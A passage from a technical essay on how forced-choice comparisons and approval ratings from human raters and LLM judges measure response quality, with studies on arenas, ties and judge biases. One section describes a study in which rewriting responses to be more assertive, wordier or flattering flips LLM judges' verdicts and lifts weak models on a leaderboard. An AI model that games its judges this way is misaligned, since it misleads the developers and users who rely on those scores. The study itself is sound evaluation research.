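If both responses improve by k, the difference becomes (q₁ + k) − (q₂ + k), which is still q₁ − q₂, so the probability stays the same. This holds for any k, so we can't determine k even with unlimited comparisons. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

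Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that the same is true of the Bradley–Terry scores in a reward model. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A reward model still scores responses to different prompts, but any ranking between them comes from how the model generalises, since no label compares them.

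Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a smell in the bathroom. In one pair of responses, both recommend safe methods and one is clearer. In another pair, both tell the user to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas, but one adds that the window should be open. If d′ = 1 within each pair, raters will pick the better response 76% of the time. A reward model that scores the better response 5 and the worse one 3.85 in both pairs fits these choices perfectly.

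Approval ratings would distinguish the pairs. In this table, the good pair's average quality is 2 standard deviations above the criterion, the mixed pair's is at the criterion, and the harmful pair's is 2 standard deviations below it.

| Pair | Approval rate, better response | Approval rate, worse response | Forced choices for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good responses | 99% | 93% | 76% |
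| One response on each side of the criterion | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| Two harmful responses | 7% | 1% | 76% |

Converting the approval rates to z-scores recovers both level and difference. The good responses have z-scores of 2.5 and 1.5, which gives a difference of 1 and a level of 2. The harmful ones have z-scores of −1.5 and −2.5, which gives the same difference but a level of −2.

Close to the criterion, two approval ratings provide as much information about a small difference as one forced choice. They also provide 1.27 units of Fisher information about the level, which forced choice discards. Far from the criterion, they provide less information about the difference but still show clearly whether the level is high or low.

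However, this level is measured relative to the raters' criterion, so it also changes when raters become stricter. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that produce videos, shows how much a level can depend on the judge. Three panels of model judges ranked nine systems almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.98. But Claude Opus 5.5 failed none of the core requirements on 84% of tasks according to one panel, 93% according to another and 52% according to the third.

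### Decisions that depend on level

A developer can find out which of two models is better without knowing how good either is in absolute terms, but many decisions about single responses require that knowledge. Suppose a chatbot drafts eight responses and sends the one a reward model scores highest. If all eight are harmful, the chatbot can at best send the least harmful one. To hold back a bad response, the developer needs a cut-off score, but a cut-off has no fixed meaning if the scores are learned only from forced choices, because their zero point is arbitrary.

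The same problem arises when a chatbot has to decide whether to admit that it doesn't know. That decision should depend on whether its best response is likely to be right, not on whether that response beats the alternatives. The problem also arises when a chatbot should refuse. If raters have to choose between the two bleach responses, they reward the one that mentions the window, although a warning against the mixture would be far better than either.

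Developers can partly solve this by making a refusal one of the two responses. The choice then works much like an approval rating in which raters approve any response they prefer to no help. Raters again differ in strictness, because some mind refusals more than others.

### How often raters call both responses bad

Many arenas, where people compare responses from anonymous models, let raters vote "both are bad" as well as "tie". The largest count of these votes is in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) gives figures for Search Arena, which compares models that search the web, and *RSI Arena* (2026) gives figures for a four-day arena held at a conference and online.

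| Arena | Votes | One response better | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 | 1,795,852 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Search Arena, single-turn conversations | 5,103 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| RSI Arena | 1,291 | 78% | 12% | 10% |

Between a tenth and a sixth of these votes record a problem that a forced choice would have hidden. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts compare research ideas written by models, "both bad" votes are rarer but clearly related to quality. The share of a model's comparisons that ended this way was 0.4% for the six highest-ranked models and 4.5% for the six lowest.

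Arenas that collect these votes often discard the information about quality level when they calculate a ranking. *CoArena* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate computers, records "both unacceptable" as a separate label because it describes quality, but then counts it as a tie. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) gives each side half a win for a "both bad" vote.

Suppose 53 raters choose response A, 17 choose B, and 30 vote "both bad". If each "both bad" vote counts as half a win for each response, A gets 68% of the votes. A would also get 68% if those 30 raters had liked both responses equally. The half-wins also make the difference between the responses look smaller. Among the 70 raters who made a choice, A won 76% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of 1.14, but 68% corresponds to only 0.75. Two weak models that often get "both bad" votes will therefore look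 closer together than two strong models that differ by the same amount.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) preserved more of this information by letting raters answer "both good" or "both bad". Over 1,900 raters compared synthetic speech in ten Indian languages, and they used the same options to judge six features, such as clarity and background noise. To predict overall preferences from the features, the researchers grouped "both good" with wins and "both bad" with losses. Their predictions were right 86% of the time on languages left out of training.

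A plain tie is harder to interpret, because the two responses may be equally good or equally bad. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a tie means that the two models are equally good, as most rating systems assume. In three arena datasets where 30–40% of votes were draws, they stopped updating the models' ratings after draws. Their predictions of later votes usually became slightly more accurate, with an average relative gain of 0.5–3% depending on the rating system. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly more likely when the models had similar ratings. Many draws may therefore mean only that the prompt was too easy to separate the models.

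*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reached a different result with Chatbot Arena data. The median tie rate was 11% across pairs of models but 21% among closely matched pairs. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues appear to have counted "both bad" votes as draws, since plain ties alone rarely reach 30–40%. If so, their draws mix easy prompts that both models answered well with hard prompts that both answered badly.

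### A rising bar for "both bad"

In Chen and colleagues' model, a rater votes "both bad" when neither response reaches the rater's criterion. These votes should therefore share the main weakness of approval ratings, and they do. In 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed since their release, the share of "both bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

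The choices between responses were much steadier. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked one response over the other showed no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). The share had fallen during the first months of the data, but those months had few votes, covering only a small set of early models.

We can roughly estimate how far the criterion moved. If two responses have the same quality q and independent noise, the probability that both fall below a criterion r is Φ(r − q)². A rise from 15.5% to 23.3% then means the criterion rose by 0.23 standard deviations. In an earlier example, a shift of about this size was enough to hide an improvement from 60% to 80% good responses. Something similar seems to have happened on Chatbot Arena. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to win 78% of the time against an average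 model from May 2023, yet the share of "both bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6% between those months.

Harder prompts could also produce more "both bad" votes. The public data contain no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues could control only for recorded features such as language, length and difficulty tags. These controls reduced the trend only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, and "both bad" votes on easy, single-turn English prompts still rose by 1.30 points a month.

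The trend also appeared within individual voters' votes (1.90 points a month), although voters were identified by network address, which several people may share. Voters who arrived later were stricter in their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere. This fits experiments by Levari and colleagues, in which people without feedback became stricter as bad examples became rarer.

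### Judging side by side and one at a time

Seeing two options together can also change which qualities people notice. Psychologists call it joint evaluation when one person judges several options side by side, and separate evaluation when each person sees only one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, the dictionary that looked new got higher offers, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.1).

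Hsee's explanation is that hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot without seeing another dictionary, but everyone can judge a torn cover. In a later study, Hsee (1998) found that when people each judged only one set of dinnerware, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

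These results favour forced choice. A rater can easily notice a rude tone or a spelling mistake in a single response, but may not realise that a list of side effects leaves out the most dangerous one until they read another response that includes it.

Joint evaluation can also make people exaggerate differences. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some students rated how happy they would be with each of several sales figures on a scale from 1 to 9, while others saw and rated only one figure.

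| Copies sold | Happiness, joint evaluation | Happiness, separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Going from 80 to 240 copies added 5.2 points when students saw all the figures, but only 0.7 points when each saw just one, and that 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Anvari and colleagues reproduced this pattern in 2021, but lists the overall outcome of their two replications as mixed.

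Chatbot users usually see one response at a time, so approval ratings resemble ordinary use more closely than forced choices do. A company might switch to a model that wins 76% of comparisons and find its users hardly any happier. In the poem experiment, though, students who saw a single figure may have circled a 7 or an 8 just to show they were pleased, which would make their ratings too coarse to reveal a real difference. Sunstein (2018) notes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that reversals between joint and separate evaluation do not settle whether either is reliable.

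### Rewriting responses to mislead a judge

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open language models as judges. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families. Two had 3 billion parameters, one had 70 billion and one had 72 billion. The judges either scored single responses from 1 to 7 or compared two responses, with ties allowed. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders to limit position bias.

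In one experiment, the researchers took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with responses from six models, and recorded which response each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the less preferred response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering while keeping its content. In one assertive version, a bus's earnings became "unequivocally $40". The researchers counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten response.

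| Style of the rewrite | Flips, comparisons | Flips, scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges weren't consistently better. Comparisons flipped more often with the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with the smaller one (38% versus 33%), but less often with the larger Qwen than with the smaller one (32% versus 38%). The experiment had no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some flips may come from the rewording itself rather than the style.

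Another experiment used 400 prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as writing in bullet points or including certain keywords. The researchers told the judges to consider only whether a response followed the instructions. Both the original and the rewritten response followed all of them, so the correct verdict was a tie. The scores tied in 85–93% of cases, but the comparisons tied in only 2–7%.

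Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether exploiting this could move models up a leaderboard. When they made the responses of the three lowest-ranked MT-Bench models more assertive, those models rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons and less in the one based on scores.

### Robust or merely insensitive?

We would expect steady scores from a judge who ignores style, but also from one who notices very little. Even a judge who likes an assertive style may show little sign of it in approval ratings. Suppose the style adds 0.5 standard deviations to the evidence for a response. The response's chance of winning against an equally good one rises from 50% to 64%. If the response is exactly at the criterion for approval, its approval rate rises even more, from 50% to 69%. But if it is 2 standard deviations above the criterion, its approval rate rises only from 97.7% to 99.4%. A scale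 from 1 to 7 has six criteria instead of one, and a small bonus changes the score only if it moves the response across one of them.

Tripathi and colleagues' best evidence for robustness comes from a test in which quality varied. The two large models judged a response that followed all three formatting instructions and others that broke one, two or three of them. Before any change in style, both methods could identify the better response, particularly when the other broke more instructions. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of the scores hardly changed. An insensitive judge would also have missed the broken instructions, so the scores really were more robust in this test.

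The leaderboard experiment suggests the opposite. Its score-based ranking placed GPT-4 among the bottom three of six models, below Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model. The ranking may have been steady, but it does not seem to have measured quality well. The two results are compatible because a judge can check formatting instructions one by one but has no such checklist for the quality of an open-ended response.

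Work with a stronger judge also suggests that many tied scores hide real differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score each response in 7,000 pairs from 0 to 100 and also compare the two directly. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although one response was better by the study's reference standard. When GPT-5 compared the responses in these pairs, it picked one 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate. If the responses in every tied pair had been equally good, it could not have done better than chance.

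*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem in measuring adjustments to how strongly a model emphasised particular values. Comparisons detected the change, with win rates of 55–65%, but scores from 0 to 10 were almost unrelated to the strength of the adjustment.

How much scores reveal also depends on the judge. *RankJudge* (2026) compared good conversations with flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good ones more than 4 points higher on average, while the three weakest judges scored them less than 1 point higher. A single comparison would have reduced each gap to a win or a loss. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down would also have hidden much of the gap, so approval ratings have only part of this advantage.

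Other studies confirm that comparisons can exaggerate differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave pairs of responses nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, but still picked winners when they compared them. Their choices often changed when they judged the same pair again. Such random changes are less harmful than a consistent preference for assertive responses. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found a consistent bias in judges of recorded speech. Every judge that compared clips preferred versions that were 6 decibels louder, but separate scores often did not show this preference.

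Some irrelevant features do affect scores, though. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that model judges' scores shifted substantially with the language of a response, but that the judges were about equally good in each language at ranking the better of two responses above the worse one. If a judge gives every Italian response a bonus, the bonus cancels out when two Italian responses are compared, but it makes a chatbot's Italian responses look better than its English ones.

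## Experiments that collected both ratings and comparisons

Several research groups have collected both ratings and comparisons of the same material, which lets us check some of the preceding calculations. Researchers need a standard for which responses are good to measure sensitivity, and they also need enough labels from each rater to measure that rater's criterion. Without a standard for good responses, they can measure only agreement between raters or between the two procedures.

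Most of these studies used scales with five or more points, which favours ratings because a coarser scale produces more ties. Suppose a good and a bad response differ by d′ = 1, and the raters' criteria on a five-point scale are one standard deviation apart and centred on the midpoint. If a coin toss breaks the ties, the difference model gives these figures:

| Judgement of the pair | Ties | Correct verdicts |
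|---|---|---|
| Two approval ratings, c = 0 | 43% | 69% |
| Two ratings on a five-point scale | 22% | 74% |
| One forced choice | 0% | 76% |

Five-point ratings are almost as accurate as forced choices here, but approval ratings are clearly less accurate. An experiment could therefore find little difference between five-point ratings and forced choices even if approval ratings would be much less accurate than either.

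### Ties and reversals

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had crowd workers and GPT-3.5 rate responses from 1 to 7 and also compare them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which response had the higher score. The two procedures gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 58.0% of the 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 judged. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.)

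Most of the disagreements involved a tie in one of the procedures:

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one procedure only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Reversals were much rarer, at about one pair in seven for people and one in eleven for GPT-3.5. But among pairs where both ratings and comparisons produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

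Noise alone could explain the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. If each method identified the better response 78% of the time and their errors were independent, they would pick different winners in 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 = 34% of pairs. Differences between people also contributed, because 13 workers gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons.

Bansal and colleagues measured how well people agreed on comparisons by checking one worker's choices against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so switching between ratings and comparisons seems to have changed the answers about as much as asking someone else. The 62.7% benchmark is somewhat lenient, because the ratings and comparisons each combined three people's labels and should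 have been steadier than one person's. Random labels with the same shares of ties would score 56%, so none of these judgements were very reliable.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a forced choice between the two responses in each pair, in both orders, and recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed with the order. This happened in 47% of pairs, so many of the ties came from position bias or noise rather than a judgement that the responses were equal.

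Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 7 for two responses shown together. The preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. The scale was the same both times, so the disagreement can't come from the difference between scoring and choosing. The researchers suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two responses side by side, as the buyers of music dictionaries did in Hsee's experiment. That may be right, but the researchers didn't collect the separate ratings twice, so we can't tell how much of the 58% was noise.

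The paper's evidence for a consistent difference in taste between raters and people comparing responses is also thin. In one example, people comparing responses preferred a dense response to a dull one, while raters marked the dense one down. The abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which raters reward density.

Approval ratings of the same responses would have produced more ties. About 80% of the responses scored above 4. If a thumbs-up meant a score above 4 and the two labels in a pair were independent, 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs would tie, compared with 41% on the seven-point scale. The share would be higher if some prompts were easier than others, because both responses to an easy prompt would tend to get a thumbs-up.

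### Reward models trained on each kind of label

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked its favourite. People judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, again using both procedures. This table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate over a random pick:

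| How people judged the picks | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Under each procedure, the reward model trained on the same kind of label had the higher win rate. But with 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point advantage in the second row could easily be chance. The 5.9-point advantage in the first row is about twice its standard error. Ties may also have narrowed the gap in the second row, because the researchers counted each tie as half a win, which pulls win rates towards 50%.

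If the pattern is real, developers should be careful about testing a model with the kind of label they used to train it. A model trained on comparisons may look better in an arena than it would to users who see one response at a time.

Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* saw both responses to a prompt, rated each on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. They could not call the responses equally good, but they could say that neither was valid. The same people gave both labels with both responses in view, so their ratings were not independent judgements of single responses. This helps explain why the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the preference (0.90).

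Even so, in roughly 12% of all pairs, annotators had a preference that the helpfulness ratings did not show. About 27% of pairs had equal ratings, and annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of those. The 12% share would probably have been larger with a thumbs up or down instead of a five-point scale.

The researchers trained reward models on the two kinds of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one response that a reward model should score above another.

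| Labels used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, direction and strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences with direction only | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences with direction and strength | 93.7 |

An extra step that extrapolated from the ratings-only model through the last model raised the score to 94.1. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so we can't tell whether ratings or preferences that included strength did better. Preferences that recorded only direction, as a forced choice does, scored lowest, and adding them to the ratings did not improve on the ratings alone.

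This is not evidence that approval ratings would beat forced choices, because the ratings had five levels and the direction-only preferences had two. A fair test would also have reduced the ratings to yes or no. The benchmark only tests which of two responses to the same prompt is better, so it doesn't measure what ratings show about how good a response is in absolute terms.

The reward model trained on ratings usually gave scores between 0 and 4, with 4 meaning perfectly helpful. The final model's scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and their zero point was arbitrary. The researchers therefore recommend the ratings model for filtering training data by an absolute cut-off.

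### Translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reported that ratings could be more reliable than comparisons. Sixteen students rated 800 German-to-English machine translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen others compared the same translations in 400 pairs and could choose "no preference". The raters judged some of the material twice.

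The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

| | Agreement between raters | Agreement of raters with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Five-point ratings, standardised for each rater | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Comparisons | 0.239 | 0.509 |

Ratings scored higher than comparisons only after standardisation, which subtracts each rater's average score and divides by the spread of their scores. The gain from 0.231 to 0.282 was statistically significant, but the difference between 0.282 and the 0.239 for comparisons was not. Raters agreed with themselves more often when they compared translations than when they rated them, but that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.16). The study is therefore weak evidence that ratings are more reliable, and it doesn't support the common view that comparisons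 always are.

The standardisation gives us a way to estimate how much the raters differed in strictness. Alpha is approximately the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between translations:

α ≈ V(translations) / [V(translations) + V(raters) + V(noise)]

Standardising removes V(raters). If the remaining variance is 1, then 0.282 of it comes from the translations and 0.718 is noise. For alpha to have been 0.231 before standardisation, V(raters) must have been 0.282/0.231 − 1 = 0.22. The standard deviation of strictness, in units of the noise, is then

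σ = √(0.22/0.718) ≈ 0.55

This is close to the 0.5 estimated from memory tests and would lower pooled sensitivity by about an eighth. The figure is probably a little high, because standardisation also removes differences in how widely raters spread their scores.

Another reason not to compare the two alphas directly is that some German sentences are harder to translate than others. When raters agree that both translations of a hard sentence are poor, their agreement raises the alpha for ratings but not the alpha for comparisons, because both translations in a pair come from the same sentence. Such differences in difficulty can greatly affect measured agreement. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores for chatbot responses was between prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27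 among responses to the same prompt.

The same effect may have helped ratings in the next part of the translation study. Kreutzer and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and checked their scores against the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human translation. The model trained on standardised ratings did better. If they made this check across different sentences, ratings had an advantage because they can show how good a translation is relative to translations of other sentences, which comparisons between translations of the same sentence cannot. This would not mean that the raters were better at telling two translations apart.

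Whether ratings or comparisons were more reliable depended on how the researchers filtered out unreliable judgements. When they kept only the most self-consistent raters, alpha rose to 0.51 for standardised ratings (eight raters) and 0.39 for comparisons (five raters). When they instead dropped the translations that raters disagreed about most, alpha was slightly higher for comparisons, at 0.35 against 0.32. Some of the unreliability in comparisons came from pairs in which both translations were similarly bad.

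### Gestures

Unlike the translation study, which used different people for each procedure, *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) had the same people use both. Each participant watched ten pairs of clips in which an animated figure spoke and gestured. They rated how human-like each clip was on a five-point scale, and also chose the more human-like clip in each pair or marked the two as equal. Half of the participants were assigned to start with the ratings and half with the comparisons. The analysis covers the 100 people who passed the attention checks.

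Comparisons were more reliable than ratings, with a reliability of 0.77 versus 0.62 for the average of 12 people's judgements. Ratings from about 25 people would be as reliable as comparisons from 12, according to the standard formula for how reliability grows with the number of raters.

Differences in strictness probably explain some of this gap, since the researchers used a measure that counts them as disagreement. If the participants varied in strictness as much as the translation raters did, correcting for this variation would raise the ratings' reliability from 0.62 to about 0.68. The rest of the gap suggests that people judged the clips more consistently when they could see both. However, the two measures are not quite equivalent, because one applies to single clips and the other to pairs.

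The procedures ranked the clips similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.46. With reliabilities of 0.62 and 0.77, noise would limit the rank correlation to about 0.49 even if both procedures measured exactly the same quality, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. So ratings and comparisons seem to have measured nearly the same thing, with different amounts of noise.

Comparisons were also faster, taking 25 seconds per pair versus 31 seconds for a page of two ratings. Given this and the difference in reliability, ratings would need about two and a half times as much working time for equally reliable results. Comparisons may have been faster partly because the website let participants play both clips at once when comparing but not when rating. Shah and colleagues also found comparisons faster, but they assigned different people to each procedure.

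Wolfert and colleagues still recommend ratings when researchers need to know whether the clips are good, which comparisons can't establish. Participants had no clear overall preference between the procedures, and 56% chose comparisons.

### Model judges that score and compare

It is easier to have a language model both rate and compare responses many times. GPT-5 did both for the 7,000 pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, and its accuracy can be checked against the reference scores.

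| | Separate scores from 0 to 100 | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when it picked a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct if ties count as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Under the difference model, the last row corresponds to a d′ of 0.38 for the scores and 1.22 for the comparisons. These values depend on the mix of pairs, which included 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. Most of the gap between the two values comes from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, so a long scale does not guarantee fine distinctions.

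Ratings often crowd together most at the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a study of model judges, reports that preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly lower. The two sets of responses in *The Coin Flip Judge?* averaged 9.3 and 9.4. If these judges gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead, nearly every response would get a thumbs-up.

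*TrustJudge* (2025) calls it "score-comparison inconsistency" when a response with the lower score wins the comparison. Some of these conflicts are bound to occur because comparisons are noisy too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared the same responses 50 times, and an average of 13.6% of their verdicts differed from their own most frequent one.

### A 4.5-fold difference in noise

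Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, give a condition under which comparisons rank responses more accurately than separate scores. Let σ_abs be the standard deviation of the noise in one score. The difference between two independent scores then has noise of √2 × σ_abs. If σ_comp is the noise in a direct comparison, comparisons are more accurate when

σ_comp < √2 × σ_abs

Under the difference model, comparisons meet this condition only if the two impressions are less noisy than separate scores or share errors that cancel out.

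To test the condition, the researchers had the language model Qwen3-14B judge creative writing that experts had already scored from 1 to 5. They report that ranking by separate scores was 4.5 times as noisy as direct comparison. This figure depends heavily on how they converted the two kinds of noise to a common scale.

The comparison noise is in units of expert quality. Qwen picked the better response in 55.1% of comparisons when the experts' scores differed by one point, which corresponds to a σ_comp of 7.85 points. The noise in Qwen's own scores is in units of its own scale, so the researchers had to convert it. They fitted a straight line to the relation between the experts' scores and Qwen's, and found that Qwen's score rose by only 0.028 for each point of expert quality. The scatter around the line was 0.707. They therefore calculated

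√2 × 0.707 / 0.028 ≈ 35.7

and divided by 7.85 to get 4.5. Some conversion is necessary, because a judge who gives every response a 3 has no noise in its scores but is useless for ranking. But dividing by a number as small as 0.028 makes the result very unstable. The line explained only 0.3% of the variance. With 1,086 responses, that implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.002 to 0.058. At the top of this range, the ratio would be about 2, and as the slope approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit.

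The ratio also depends on which pairs we use. Zhao and colleagues report comparison accuracy for four gaps in expert quality but calculated the ratio only for the smallest. The last two columns here apply their method to all four:

| Gap in expert scores | Accuracy of comparisons | Ratio of noise | Accuracy expected from separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 55.1% | 4.5 | 51.1% |
| 2 points | 63.5% | 6.1 | 52.2% |
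| 3 points | 64.4% | 4.4 | 53.4% |
| 4 points | 56.2% | 1.4 | 54.5% |

For a gap of one point, 4.5 times as much noise lowers accuracy from 55% to 51%. Qwen could hardly judge this writing with either method. Its comparisons contained some information about quality, and its scores contained almost none. The factor of 4.5 is too uncertain to apply to other judges, let alone to people.

The paper also compares training a language model on scores from a reward model called WorldPM ("point-based" training) with training it on whether Qwen preferred its responses to those of other models. After 500 training steps, the point-based model won 49.0% of its comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Models trained with the same algorithm against one fixed opponent won between 37.6%, with the weakest opponent, and 51.2%. The model whose opponents changed as it improved also won 51.2%.

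The results may show whether it helps to compare responses during training instead of scoring them with an existing reward model. They provide no evidence about labels from people who rated single responses, because WorldPM is a Bradley–Terry reward model that had itself learned from comparisons. The methods also used different judges, which is another reason not to treat this as a test of ratings against comparisons.

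### Preferences that scores miss

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* audited speech judges by changing one feature of a recording at a time. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the original recordings and versions 6 decibels louder the same average score, but the louder version won 59% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Another, UniSRM, gave 86% of recordings an identical score with a second of silence added to each end. When it compared the two versions, the padded one won only 7% of the time.

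Judges that compared clips also favoured wordier versions of the same sentence, choosing them 71% of the time on average. The wordier versions had no consistent advantage when clips were scored separately. Human listeners who compared some of the same clips chose the wordier version only 55% of the time, which could be chance, so people did not clearly share the judges' preference. As in Tripathi and colleagues' tests of assertive rewrites, a procedure that detects small differences can also give more influence to differences that shouldn't count.

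Scores sometimes showed effects that comparisons did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored recordings about half a point higher when they had extra silence, but showed no preference between recordings with and without it in comparisons. UniSRM gave angry speech lower scores than neutral speech, but did not prefer the neutral version in comparisons.

Position bias may have made the effects in comparisons look smaller than they are. When another judge, SpeechJudge-GRM, compared wordy and concise clips, it chose the second clip 92% of the time. The results were averaged over both orders, which shrinks the apparent preference.

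### The missing experiment

The studies differ in who made the judgements and in what the results can be checked against:

| Study | Who rated and compared | Standard of quality | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Different people; one model | None | Agreement |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | The same people, with both responses in view | A benchmark for the reward models | Accuracy of the reward models |
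| Kreutzer and colleagues | Different people | None for the raters | Agreement and, indirectly, variation in strictness |
| Wolfert and colleagues | The same people | None for single clips | Agreement and speed |
| *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* | One model | Reference scores | Sensitivity |
| Zhao and colleagues | One model | Expert scores | Sensitivity |
| *Louder, Longer, Livelier* | The same models | Known changes to the recordings | Sensitivity to particular features |

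The direct evidence on sensitivity comes from language models. The human studies suggest that comparisons are about as reliable as ratings, or more so, and that differences in strictness account for some of the noise in ratings. But none of these studies estimated any rater's criterion or used yes-or-no ratings.

To measure how much approval ratings lose in practice, researchers would need the same people to give approval ratings and make forced choices on responses of known quality. Yeshurun and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with simple perceptual stimuli. For chatbots, researchers could create bad responses by inserting errors into copies of correct ones. Each rater would approve or disapprove of 100 good and 100 bad responses shown one at a time, and choose the better response in 100 pairs made from other responses, with the good response first in half of the pairs.

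If d′ is about 1, each rater's sensitivity would have a standard error of about 0.19 in either task. That is too imprecise to compare the tasks for one person, but with 50 raters the average difference between tasks would have a standard error of about 0.04. At the speeds in the gesture study, each person would need about an hour and a half, or longer for long responses. The gesture study is too small for such estimates because, with ten pairs per person, the standard error of each d′ would be about 0.6, even if we converted the ratings to yes or no and knew which clips were good.

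If each rater has the same d′ in both tasks but pooling everyone's approval ratings gives a lower one, the loss would come from differences in strictness between raters, and a company could recover much of it by recording who gave each label. If individual raters have a higher d′ in forced choices, seeing two responses together makes the judgement itself easier, and adjusting for strictness would not make up for that. Forced choices could also give a lower d′. If raters with a true d′ of 1 approve or disapprove each response separately and guess when the verdicts match, their apparent d′ in forced choices would be only 0.71.

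The experiment would also measure each rater's criterion with a standard error of about 0.09. Researchers could then estimate how much people vary in strictness when they judge chatbot responses, instead of inferring this from memory tests and ratings of translations.

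## What training algorithms do with approval labels

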